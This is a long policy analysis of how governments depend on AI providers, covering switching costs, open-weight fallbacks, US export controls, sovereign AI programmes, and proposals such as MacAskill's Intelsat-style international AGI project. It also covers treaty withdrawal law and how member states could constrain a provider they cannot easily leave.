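Changing from one model to another is often a small technical job. A company's software sends text to an address and reads the reply, and a programmer can change that address in an afternoon. Checking that the new model does the work equally well is harder. A hospital that has spent a year refining its instructions to one model and testing the results must repeat some of that work. Software agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, need more retesting than chatbots because an early mistake can spoil every later step.

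Surveys suggest that businesses rarely switch AI suppliers but often use more than one. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, reported in mid-2025 that 11 percent of the businesses it surveyed had changed suppliers in the past year. Another 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in AI companies, found in 2025 that 37 percent of the executives it surveyed used five or more models, up from 29 percent the year before.

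The low rate of switching could mean that customers are locked in, or only that their supplier kept improving. Many customers use several models, which fits the second explanation better because a company that already uses five can easily move work between them. In 2025 the economist Andrey Fradkin studied OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. He found that developers adopted new models within weeks and that applications commonly used several at once. Developers who choose OpenRouter probably care more than most about being able to switch, so his results may overstate how flexible ordinary customers are.

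AI customers can protect themselves cheaply against losing a provider by keeping a second model available. Unlike a second bank-messaging network, a second model is fully useful to a company even if nobody else adopts it. But using models from five American companies gives little protection against a US government order that covers all of them.

### Open-weight models

The main protection against such an order is an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own hardware. Nobody can switch off a copy that a government already holds, and Chinese companies now release many of the best ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models matched the general ability of the best closed models after about four months. By that estimate, a government that lost every American model could switch to one about four months behind the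 best, provided that it had the computers to run it.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The British and American government institutes that test AI models jointly assessed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. In one test, models tried to break into a simulated corporate network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

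| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts (strongest closed models) | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Browser flaws it could use to run its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability. Ordinary foreign customers get those models with the safeguards on, and the models may refuse to carry out attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. A foreign government without access to a version like Mythos 5 might therefore find Kimi K3 more useful for testing its own defences than one would expect from the table. But, based on the same figures, the fallback is weakest in the field where Washington has been most inclined to restrict access.

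Running such a model is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, and serving thousands of officials at once would take many more. A smaller model would be cheaper to run but less capable.

The supply of future open-weight models is also uncertain. China could restrict what its companies publish, and there were reports in July that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 company founders and members wrote to American officials to oppose them, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a statement defending open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own lawfully obtained copies of open-weight models and the means to run them. Those copies would still work after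 a ban but would fall further behind newer models each year.

### Losing the model, the cloud or the chips

Suppose a tax office in Lisbon uses an American model on an American company's cloud to sort letters from taxpayers. If it loses only the model, it can move to another one, perhaps on the same cloud, and the letters pile up for a few days. If it loses the cloud, it also loses the computers that would run an open-weight replacement, and perhaps access to its own files. It would then need space in another data centre, which may take months to arrange.

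If Portugal loses the right to buy advanced chips, the chips already in its data centres keep working, but the country cannot replace them as they age or add more as demand grows. The harm comes slowly, so the government has time to look for other suppliers, although few make comparable chips.

Keeping servers at home gives a state only partial protection. Abdillahi points out that American export controls apply to the technology and the company that supplies it, so an order could cover an American firm's servers in Nairobi as well as those in Virginia. The June order also affected Anthropic's models on other companies' clouds. An African government running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have been affected, but Abdillahi notes that African states have almost no AI infrastructure of their own.

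In November 2026 the United States Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies, among others, from using restricted chips through data centres in third countries. A data centre anywhere now needs American permission to receive advanced chips if it gives such companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Chips already installed can also come under the rule if their owner starts serving those companies, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

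The same rule ended the Biden administration's January 2025 control on exporting the trained parameters of advanced closed models, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need a licence, with some exceptions. The Commerce Department could still issue another order like the one in June, because it relied then on older powers that remain in force. Foreign states therefore remain exposed to sudden cut-offs from models, and several now face tighter controls on the hardware they would need for an alternative.

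### Sovereign AI programmes

Many governments have responded by paying for "sovereign AI", AI that they control themselves. CNAS found in April 2026 that the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounted for more than two-thirds of the investment that governments had disclosed. About 70 percent of the projects it tracked had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners were American. CNAS concluded that national data centres mostly move a country's dependence from one part of the American supply chain to another. Stanford researchers have found that many programmes described as sovereign still rely on American firms.

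The Emirates have gone furthest. They have reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, published the Falcon family of open-weight models, and agreed with the United States on a huge data-centre campus. In return they accepted American conditions on chips and limits on cooperation with China. The November rule still requires a licence for advanced chips going to the Emirates unless only approved companies are involved. The Emirates now have better AI and a closer relationship with Washington, but they still depend on the United States.

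The cost of independence from AI providers is rising quickly. The European Union wants four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A cluster of that size costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. Colossus 2, a single American site, already has about 550,000 chips. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a programme that could afford to match the leaders this year would need more than twelve times as much money to do so two years later. The European gigafactories would also use imported chips.

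A state can match older models much more cheaply. As methods improve, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is roughly a 23-fold reduction over three years. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would therefore cost a few million in 2026. India has taken this route by supporting Sarvam, a company whose models are trained on Indian languages and used in health and education.

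For a state with little capability of its own, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend computers that can run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services. They estimate that the computers would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, adapting a model to a national language a few million more, and keeping staff who can test and run these systems tens of millions a year.

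These sums would buy an outside option for routine work such as sorting documents, checking software for known faults and reading security logs. They would do much less for a state that needed the best available model to find unknown weaknesses in its power grid. Europe waited seventeen years between proposing Galileo and using it, but a government can download a usable AI model today. However, that model may be well behind the frontier within a year, while a navigation system remains useful for decades, so a state that wants a lasting outside option in AI has to keep paying to update it.

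## Proposals for an international AI provider, and how leaving could become prohibitive

Since 2023, researchers have proposed that states develop frontier AI together and supply it to themselves, which could let them share the rising cost of staying near the frontier. No such body exists, so any estimate of how hard it would be to leave one has to be based on the proposals' terms and on comparisons with other systems.

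### Who would supply whom

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced models and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly. One of its precedents is Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. The Collaborative could also offer access as a reward to states that accept rules on AI, such as limits on military development. Its experts could use the models to repair security holes in critical infrastructure. The paper gives no terms for leaving the Collaborative, but a state that gained access by accepting the rules would presumably lose it by abandoning them.

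Three months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the work people can. Under their proposal, one secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train an advanced model. Member states would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic). They would also withhold AI chips from states that refused to sign and from signatories that broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, argues for the same consortium and says that a worldwide cap on computing power would keep the consortium out of a dangerous race. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss withdrawal.

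Other plans are modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants many countries and companies to pool their resources in one civilian project. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* would start with European states and trusted partners such as Canada, and leave ultimate control with the member countries. In February 2026 the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens again called for a single European centre, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

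CERN is fairly easy to leave. Its convention lets a member withdraw on notice, and Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. Spanish physicists could still read CERN's results because it publishes them. A country that left an AI centre that kept its models secret for security reasons would have much less to fall back on. The centre's founders may also want a stronger hold on members than a laboratory needs, because a frontier AI programme would need far more money. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* credits CERN's stable, long-term funding to the treaty that binds its members.

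*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing power but too little to keep up alone. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their companies would get guaranteed, cheap access to the models. The partnership would not stop anyone else from training or selling AI. The proposal includes no terms for withdrawal.

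Two further plans depend on the great powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, and that states without a certified system of AI regulation lose the right to import advanced chips. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai and open to any state, which aims to widen access to AI, but it has not proposed that the organization build frontier models. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) found in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that the organization still had no charter, budget or voting rules in June.

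### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed plan is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 26 January 2026). It includes a draft treaty, in plain English, for a body modelled on the Intelsat satellite system. MacAskill wants democracies to be able to slow AI development at dangerous moments without any one country controlling the result. He expects many of the details to be wrong, and Forethought describes the plan in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) as work in progress that it does not intend to continue.

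The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight would hold 15 percent in total. The treaty would reserve 10 percent for countries "in good standing", and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no votes.

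The United States could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (its trained parameters), amending the treaty or judging whether an outside state is in good standing, would need two-thirds of the votes.

The two-thirds rule may be a weaker check than it looks. At the start, the 23 percent would all be unsold. If unsold shares carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to meet the threshold alone. The same would be true if companies bought all of those shares. MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree, but his draft treaty does not, so under the draft the United States might be able to rewrite the treaty by itself.

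A member would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ FLOP. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that limit in about four months. Each of the European Union's planned gigafactories would have about that many chips, so the rule would cover the main alternative that Europe is trying to build. A member with approval would also have to accept checks that its model could not do much to automate AI research. In return, members would get votes, profits in proportion to their investment, and the right to buy frontier chips.

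An outside state would stay in good standing as long as it did not exceed the training limit without permission or attack a member. It would get a small share of the profits, limited access to the project's models and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A state that lost its good standing would lose all of this and any AI-related trade.

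If New Zealand left but stayed below the training limit, it would lose its votes and its right to buy chips, but it could remain a customer. If it left to train a frontier model with other countries, it would also lose the service and the trade. The terms for leaving are therefore fairly mild unless a country tries to become independent of the provider, in which case they are severe.

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. This may be an oversight, since the 1964 Intelsat agreement let members leave on three months' notice. MacAskill makes the terms interim, and definitive ones are due five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's weaker members gained from a similar promise because their alternatives improved while they waited. If an AI project's lead grew instead, its weaker members would enter the new negotiations with less bargaining power than they had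 when they joined.

### Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause

Under Article 54 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no terms for leaving, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state withdrawing on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

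Article 62 offers a narrower way out when circumstances have fundamentally changed in a way the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) studies treaties that would restrict AI development rather than supply AI. Finke thinks Article 62 might apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But negotiators would almost certainly have discussed that possibility, so a departing state could hardly call it unforeseen.

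Argentina has tested the rule at the World Health Organization (WHO), whose constitution has no withdrawal clause. In March 2025 it notified the United Nations, which keeps the treaty's records, of its withdrawal. According to *Colaboración dentro del sistema de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the UN's legal counsel replied that she could not determine whether to accept the notice and would be guided by the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body. Bosi's *Can the US Leave the WHO* concludes from the drafting records that the founders accepted withdrawal only for a state facing an amendment it could not agree to.

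In January 2026 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, advised that Argentina's notice of withdrawal "should not be accepted as effective" (Think Global Health, *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*, 2026). Argentina still declared its departure complete when the one-year notice period ended (Buenos Aires Times, *Argentina finalises withdrawal from World Health Organization after one-year process*, 2026). In May the World Health Assembly took note of the notification without recognising the withdrawal, a compromise that left Argentina's legal status open, according to Sassmannshausen's *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (2026).

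Argentina has in practice left the WHO despite the missing withdrawal clause, but its membership and dues are still in dispute. A state that left an AI provider could face a similar dispute with more at stake, because the remaining members might treat it as a member in breach rather than a former member. The distinction would matter less in MacAskill's plan, where an outside state would also lose its good standing for unapproved training. A more useful precedent is the exception made by the WHO's founders, which let members leave over an amendment they could not accept. If one member of an AI provider might be able to amend the treaty alone, the others have a strong reason to demand at least that right to leave.

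Negotiators could also write an ordinary exit clause. For a treaty limiting AI, Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. That period would let members respond to a rival outside the treaty. It would be short for a state leaving an AI provider, because the state would have to find computers, adapt a replacement model and retest its public services. A longer notice period, during which the provider had to keep serving the state, would be better for it.

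### How the cost of leaving could rise from 25 to 100

A legal right to leave has little value to a state that would lose too much by using it. The invented member, with V = 100, A = 90 and S = 15, starts with a cost of exit of 25. The table shows five changes, each of an invented size, that raise it to 100.

| Change | A | S | Cost of exit (100 − A + S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 15 | 25 |
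| Ban on training outside the project | 70 | 15 | 45 |
| The provider's lead widens | 60 | 15 | 55 |
| Members rebuild work and skills around the system | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Members rely on it for cyber defence | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| Penalties on leavers | 40 | 40 | 100 |

At the end, a member that leaves gets 40 − 40 = 0, so the operator could impose a burden equal to the whole value of the service and the member would still gain nothing by leaving.

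**A ban on outside training** lowers A. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could turn to its older models or to a rival company. If the provider were the only lawful source of frontier models, anyone who left would have to use models trained below the legal limit. MacAskill's draft lets the project change that limit, so the provider would control how capable competing models could be. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time as training methods improve.

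A ban also lowers A for states that never join, so refusing becomes a worse option. A state therefore has the most bargaining power before the ban takes effect. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition first and then negotiate with the United States together.

**A widening lead** lowers A further. Abecassis and colleagues give several reasons to expect one. Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to serve to one more customer, which favours a few large suppliers. The leaders can fund their next models from their earnings, and AI may eventually do much of the research that improves AI. MacAskill's plan would widen the lead deliberately, by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would fund on their own.

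A leaver can fall further behind the leading models in ability even if its lag in months stays the same. Suppose its model is always four months behind. If some measured ability of the leading models doubles every four months, the leaver's model has half as much of it. If progress speeds up and the ability doubles every two months, the leaver's model has a quarter as much. The gap matters little for sorting letters but could matter a lot for research or defence.

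**Rebuilding work and skills** around the system raises S. After ten years of letting AI assess tax returns, a ministry might have few people left who could do the work or notice when a new model did it badly. It would have written its instructions, tests and procedures for one provider's models. Abecassis and colleagues point out that citizens cannot opt out of public services the way customers can leave a private firm. A government therefore could not let its tax office stop working while it switched, and would probably have to run the old and new systems side by side and pay for both.

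**Cyber defence** affects both A and S. A state might use the provider's models to find flaws in its power grid before attackers did. After leaving, it would have to defend itself with a weaker model while some of its attackers still had the strongest ones. Open-weight models have lagged furthest in this field. The provider might also hold a record of every flaw its models had found, so a careful government would want to check all those systems again, which adds to S.

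**Penalties on leavers** can also worsen a state's alternatives, by cutting it off from chips or trade in AI products, and raise its cost of moving, by making it settle debts or give up its shares. Some penalties would apply even if they weren't designed for leavers. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that a coalition restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and block imports of their AI services, so that more states join. A member that left would face the same restrictions.

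Supporters of such penalties have a serious reason for them, since a ban meant to prevent dangerous AI would not last if a member could buy advanced chips, leave, and then train whatever it liked. But Finke expects that a state with too little freedom under an agreement will be more likely to violate it. Very heavy penalties for leaving might therefore lead a dissatisfied member to train a model in secret, which the others would probably find harder to deal with than an open departure.

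### Why leaving might stay affordable

Most of the increase in the table depends on the provider having no close rival, but the bridge powers' partnership would have several. Suppose American companies' models were slightly better than the partnership's own, so that A was 105. With S at 15, leaving would cost 100 − 105 + 15 = 10. Members would stay mainly for protection against a foreign government cutting them off. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites the June suspension as an example of that risk. If Washington behaved well for some years, some members might stop paying, just as Intelsat's richest members lost interest once they had cables.

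Network effects are also weaker than in bank messaging, though they could grow if governments' AI systems began to deal directly with one another in a format that only the provider supported.

Open-weight models would reduce what a member lost by leaving, even under a ban. A member that left could keep the copies it already had. It could also train new models below the limit, and these would improve as training methods did, unless the provider kept lowering the limit.

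The ban would also not cover countries that ignored it. MacAskill would invite China to join, but China might refuse, and its companies might keep publishing strong open-weight models. Downloading one would not breach either of the draft's two tests for good standing. A state that left might then have an alternative that the provider could not take away, though this would depend on what Beijing allowed.

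The founders could choose a product that is easy to leave. Abecassis and colleagues do not settle whether their partnership would license its models, run them centrally or publish them. If it published the weights, a departing member would lose only the later versions and its say over them. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, want middle powers to expand a non-profit service that already gives the public access to open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. They accept that these models lag behind the frontier, and closing the gap would take the pooled computing power and staff that the larger proposals call for. Publishing a model also gives it to everyone, so founders who feared misuse would probably not publish their strongest one.

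Shared technical standards can keep S low. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to files, databases and other tools, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. An agency that connects its records through such a standard does not have to rebuild every connection when it changes models. Members could protect themselves further by keeping their own records, instructions and test results outside the provider's system.

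AI agents may also make the move itself cheaper. Suppose a tax office has 2,000 sets of instructions written for the provider's model. An agent could rewrite them for a new model, run both models on last year's letters and list the cases where they disagreed, so that staff only had to check those. The comparison would miss mistakes that both models made, and security approval and retraining might still take months. If the best agents belonged to the provider, the office would also have to finish the job before it lost access to them.

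In the table, agents could reduce the original switching cost of 15 and the 15 from rebuilt work. If they cut this combined 30 to 10, S would fall from 40 to 20 and the cost of exit from 100 to 80. If the ban, the wider lead, the reliance for defence and the penalties were also absent, A would be 90, S would be 10 and the cost of exit would be 20. Easier migration therefore helps most when there is a good alternative.

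### The conditions that matter most

The most important condition is probably whether anyone outside the project may build and supply comparable models, because the cost of switching ends once a state has moved, while a worse alternative costs it something every year. If the switching cost, S = 40, stands for an outlay of 200 over five years, a government that plans over fifteen years can count it as about 13 a year. The annual cost of exit then falls from 100 to 73, but the 60 from the worse alternative remains.

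The faster AI progressed, the sooner a departing state's last copy of a model would become outdated. If progress slowed, open-weight models could catch up and a ban would have less effect. If AI began to improve itself quickly and the provider kept the results secret, a state that could have left easily two years earlier might no longer be able to do so.

Members would also face very different costs of leaving. Under MacAskill's plan, half of the project's computers would be in the United States, and the possible contractors he names, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are all American-owned. If the United States left, it might have A = 95 and S = 10, a cost of exit of 15, compared with 100 for New Zealand. The United States, which would hold a majority of the votes, could then leave most easily. MacAskill recognises the danger that it might take over the data centres. He proposes splitting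 the encrypted weights among the founders and giving the leaders of each founding country a switch that can shut the data centres down.

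## How members could discipline a provider they cannot leave

If each member would lose 100 a year by leaving an AI provider, the provider's managers would know that a lone threat to leave was a bluff. But members would supply much of the money, chips, electricity and computer sites the provider needs, so a few of them acting together might have leverage that none has alone.

### Three leavers or four

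Suppose ten members each pay the provider 10 a year, and it needs 70 a year to run. It can still run if three leave, but a fourth departure would cut its income to 60 and force it to stop.

Any four members therefore seem able to close it, but the other six could keep it open by paying about 11.7 each instead of 10. They would probably do so unless they shared the complaint, because the service is worth 100 a year to each of them. A threat to stop paying is weak when a service is worth far more than it costs to run, and such a service is also the hardest to leave.

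Commercial income weakens the threat further. If companies pay the provider 30 a year for access, seven members must leave before it runs short. If companies pay 70, all ten can leave without it running short. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, by William MacAskill, would let companies and individuals buy non-voting shares. That would reduce what governments have to pay, but it would also give the project money that governments could not withdraw.

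Now suppose one member pays 52 and the other nine share the remaining 48, about 5.3 each. The large member can stop the provider on its own. Six of the small members would have to leave to have any effect, and the provider would then be only 2 short, which the large member could easily pay.

Founders could rule out a rescue by writing a minimum membership into the treaty. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) cites a convention on road signals that would end if fewer than five states remained. He suggests that such a rule may act as a tipping point and move all members to a new arrangement at once. An AI treaty could end the provider's mandate when a fourth member left, even if someone offered to fund it. Four members could then end a service that six wanted to keep, so founders might prefer the fourth departure to trigger a conference on new terms.

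Powerful members can also leave together at the expense of weaker ones. Helfer describes how the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old world trade agreement, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new World Trade Organization. The new organization's rules came as a single package, so developing countries had to accept obligations that favoured the two largest markets or lose access to the system.

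### Why each of the four hesitates

Suppose the service is worth 100 to each of ten members, and the provider imposes a burden of 60 on each, including the fee. A member that stays keeps 40, and a member that leaves alone gets 0. If four members give final notice together, the provider cuts the burden to 20 before they have moved, and all ten members then keep 80.

Each of the four members can stay, which yields a certain 40, or join, which yields 80 if the other three follow through and 0 if any of them backs out. It should join only if it thinks the chance that all three will follow through is above 50 percent. If each of them is 80 percent reliable and they decide independently, that chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. If each is 75 percent reliable, it is 42 percent and the member should stay. Four governments that mostly trust one another could therefore still fail to act.

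Recruiting two more members than the four needed would help a lot. If six members agree to give notice, each needs only three of the other five to follow through. If each member is 80 percent likely to follow through, the chance that at least three of the five will is 94 percent. However, members that stay out also get the lower burden, so each has a reason to let others take the risk.

Giving notice to leave is less risky for members if they can withdraw the notice, as the United States did at the Universal Postal Union in 2019. But the provider will then take the notice less seriously.

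Crémer, Biglaiser and Veiga (2022), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, model the same hesitation among users of online platforms, who get occasional chances to move to a new platform and can wait for a later chance. In some circumstances each user prefers to wait until others have moved. If they all wait, nobody moves, even when moving would benefit everyone.

Leaving also affects a state's other relationships. The political scientist Averell Schmidt studied all the treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state withdraws from one, the other members ratify 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. That is an average over very different treaties, and an AI provider's members might react more strongly or hardly at all.

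Governments could reduce the danger of going first by signing a conditional promise. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* recommends that its proposed pact take effect only when the signatories represent at least 20 percent of the world's economy and 20 percent of its population. Until then, no signatory has to act in a group too small to matter. The four members could likewise sign a notice that takes effect only when all four have signed, so a member whose partners refused to sign would still have its 40.

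### Side deals

The provider needs to win over only one of the four. Cutting the burden from 60 to 20 for ten members would cost it 400, while privately offering one of the four a burden of 10 would cost it 50. That member would be left with 90, more than it would get from the general reform, and the other three could no longer stop the provider.

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested a similar problem in an experiment. A seller offered buyers exclusive contracts, and if enough of them signed, a rival could not profitably enter the market. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, buyers who could talk to one another were better at resisting and received more generous offers. Landeo and Spier compared this version to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. When the seller could vary its offers,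 it made divide-and-conquer offers and was more likely to keep the rival out.

The experiment suggests that letting members talk will not be enough if the provider can make private deals, although governments have more at stake than people in a laboratory and deal with one another for decades. A treaty could require the provider to publish its terms for each member and extend any concession to all of them, which would raise the cost of buying off one member from 50 to 500.

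### Money and appointments

Members can also withhold money without leaving. This suits an AI provider in one respect, because most of a model's cost comes before anyone uses it, so members that refuse to fund the next model can keep using the current one while they argue. MacAskill proposes selling the project's shares in stages to finance successive training runs, which could let members decide before each run whether to fund it.

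His voting rules would waste much of that opportunity. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for listed major decisions, including which company builds the models and when each one is released. The list omits the budget and the appointment of managers, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could decide both alone. Even Intelsat's lopsided 1964 terms required some support from other members for the budget.

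A provider could resist by building up reserves, selling more to companies or asking for funding several years in advance. It would have a good argument for advance funding, since nobody can build a large data centre on money that might disappear after a year. Members could commit money for buildings over a long period and still vote separately on each training run.

### Auditors and courts

An auditor would have to check which model each member was getting, who could see that member's data and whether the provider was obeying its own rules. The provider could refuse access on security grounds, or show the auditor a better model than the one it gave to members. Auditors could detect such a substitution by collecting answers that members had actually received and comparing them with the model they inspected. Members would need to appoint the auditors and give them a broad remit. SWIFT's overseers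 knew for years about the American subpoenas for SWIFT data but thought the matter lay outside their remit.

Courts could enforce rulings against a provider, as they did against governments in the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. Weiler (1991), in *The Transformation of Europe*, distinguishes leaving the Community from "selective exit", in which a government stays but ignores inconvenient obligations. From 1963 the European Court of Justice let individuals rely on Community law in their own countries' courts, and from 1964 it held that this law prevailed over conflicting national law. Citizens could then challenge their government in national courts for breaking Community rules. Weiler thinks national judges accepted these decisions partly because they gave even the lowest courts the power to review legislation.

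Those rulings bound governments, whereas under an AI treaty courts would need to bind the provider. A hospital in Lisbon could then sue if the provider degraded its service or misused its records. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so the founders would have to waive the provider's immunity in advance.

The hospital would then have to collect its damages. In MacAskill's plan, half of the computers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, so a Portuguese judge would find nothing in Portugal to seize. The treaty could let a member deduct unpaid damages from its dues. The sums might be small, but the member could deduct them without the provider's cooperation.

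### Chips, power and the off switch

Some members could deny the provider things it could not quickly replace, even with money. MacAskill lists threats that other countries could use to get the United States to join an international project. Countries that supply chips and chip-making machines could withhold them or sell them to China instead. Others could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI. He thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because joining would require so little of the United States.

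The same refusals would work more slowly against a provider that already existed. Its existing chips would keep running, so refusing it new ones would mostly delay its next model. That delay could hurt the provider quickly if models became outdated within a year, though a provider expecting trouble would stockpile chips. Refusing electricity would work sooner, once the data centre's backup generators ran out of fuel, but only the government of a country with a data centre could do it.

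MacAskill proposes giving each founding country's leaders a shutdown switch. Using it would also cut off their own country, so they could credibly threaten to use it only over something worse than losing the service, such as an American seizure of the whole project. The switch would be of little use against an unfair price or a slow reply.

His plan splits the model's weights among the nine founders, and six would have to agree to decrypt them. Four founders could therefore block decryption, if the technology works. But a data centre already running the model would have decrypted it, so the provider probably couldn't start the model somewhere new but could keep running it where it was.

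Governments should not count on such switches until someone has built and tested them. Finke discusses proposals for the parties to an AI treaty to hold keys to one another's infrastructure, but he assumes in his own analysis that no such system exists. Without one, he expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### Equal service

A provider could punish a critic without cutting it off. It could answer more slowly, give the critic less computing power at busy times, deliver updates late or quietly supply a slightly weaker model. Officials might not notice, because a model's answers vary anyway.

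Suppose the normal model gets 90 percent of a ministry's tasks right and the version given to a critic of the provider gets 87 percent. Auditors would need to compare about 1,800 tasks from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A group of governments could afford that. The provider could cheat if it recognised the test, so members could send all their requests through a shared gateway that removed the sender's name. The contents would still identify some senders, since most letters about Portuguese tax would come from Portugal.

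A duty to serve everyone equally would also help members act together, because it would prohibit private deals like the one that broke up the four. SWIFT had to promise open admission after La Poste complained to a regulator, but an AI provider would also have to treat members equally after admitting them. The hardest cases would involve models with dangerous abilities. A provider might refuse a critic its strongest model for finding software flaws and say that the critic's security was too poor, which might be true. An outside panel would have to make that decision, because the provider could otherwise refuse access as a punishment.

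### Replacing the operator

ICANN's users can, in principle, move the root zone to another operator, but an operator taking over an AI service would need far more, including the models, the training software, the data centres and hundreds of engineers who understood them.

MacAskill's plan would, in principle, make it easier to replace the developer, because the project would own the models and hire a company to develop them. The members could dismiss the company and keep its work. But they would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block the change, and all the companies he names as possible contractors are American.

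The company could make itself hard to replace by leaving its methods undocumented, and could argue that handing over the weights would create a security risk. Members could hire two companies from the beginning and have the second regularly run the first one's models from its own copy of the records. That would cost more and give more people access to the models, but members would learn whether a handover was possible before they needed one.

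### A date for new terms

The founders of an AI provider could set a date for renegotiating its terms, as Intelsat's founders did. Finke considers a version for treaties that limit AI, in which the agreement expires on a fixed date unless a conference extends it. Everybody can tell whether the date has arrived, so there is little to dispute. Finke also warns that companies that expect the agreement to lapse can prepare to race ahead, and that the conference gives lobbyists an obvious target.

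The default outcome if the conference fails matters as much as the conference's date. If the old terms continue, as they did at Intelsat, the stronger members gain by delaying. If the service ends, the members that rely on it most will accept almost any terms. The founders could instead choose a default that puts pressure on the stronger members, such as automatically cutting the largest member's voting share to 40 percent.

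The date should also be much earlier than MacAskill's, which could be as late as 2045. A conference every two years would be tiresome, but it would happen before the members had lost most of their bargaining power.

### A fallback and the drills to use it

The invented member's alternative is worth A = 40 and switching costs S = 40, so its cost of exit is 100 − 40 + 40 = 100. Suppose it pays for a fallback that raises A to 70, and practises using it until S falls to 20. Its cost of exit is then 100 − 70 + 20 = 50. If the provider now imposes a burden of 60, the member does better by leaving on its own, without the three partners it needed before. The provider therefore has a reason to keep the burden below 50.

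Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, suggests a fallback in the form of a frontier AI project among allies, costing about $500 billion. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* presents it as the only true hedge if the United States restricts access and other forms of leverage fail. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht says none of these countries could pay for it alone. He also expects some readers to take his plan as proof that such a project would never work.

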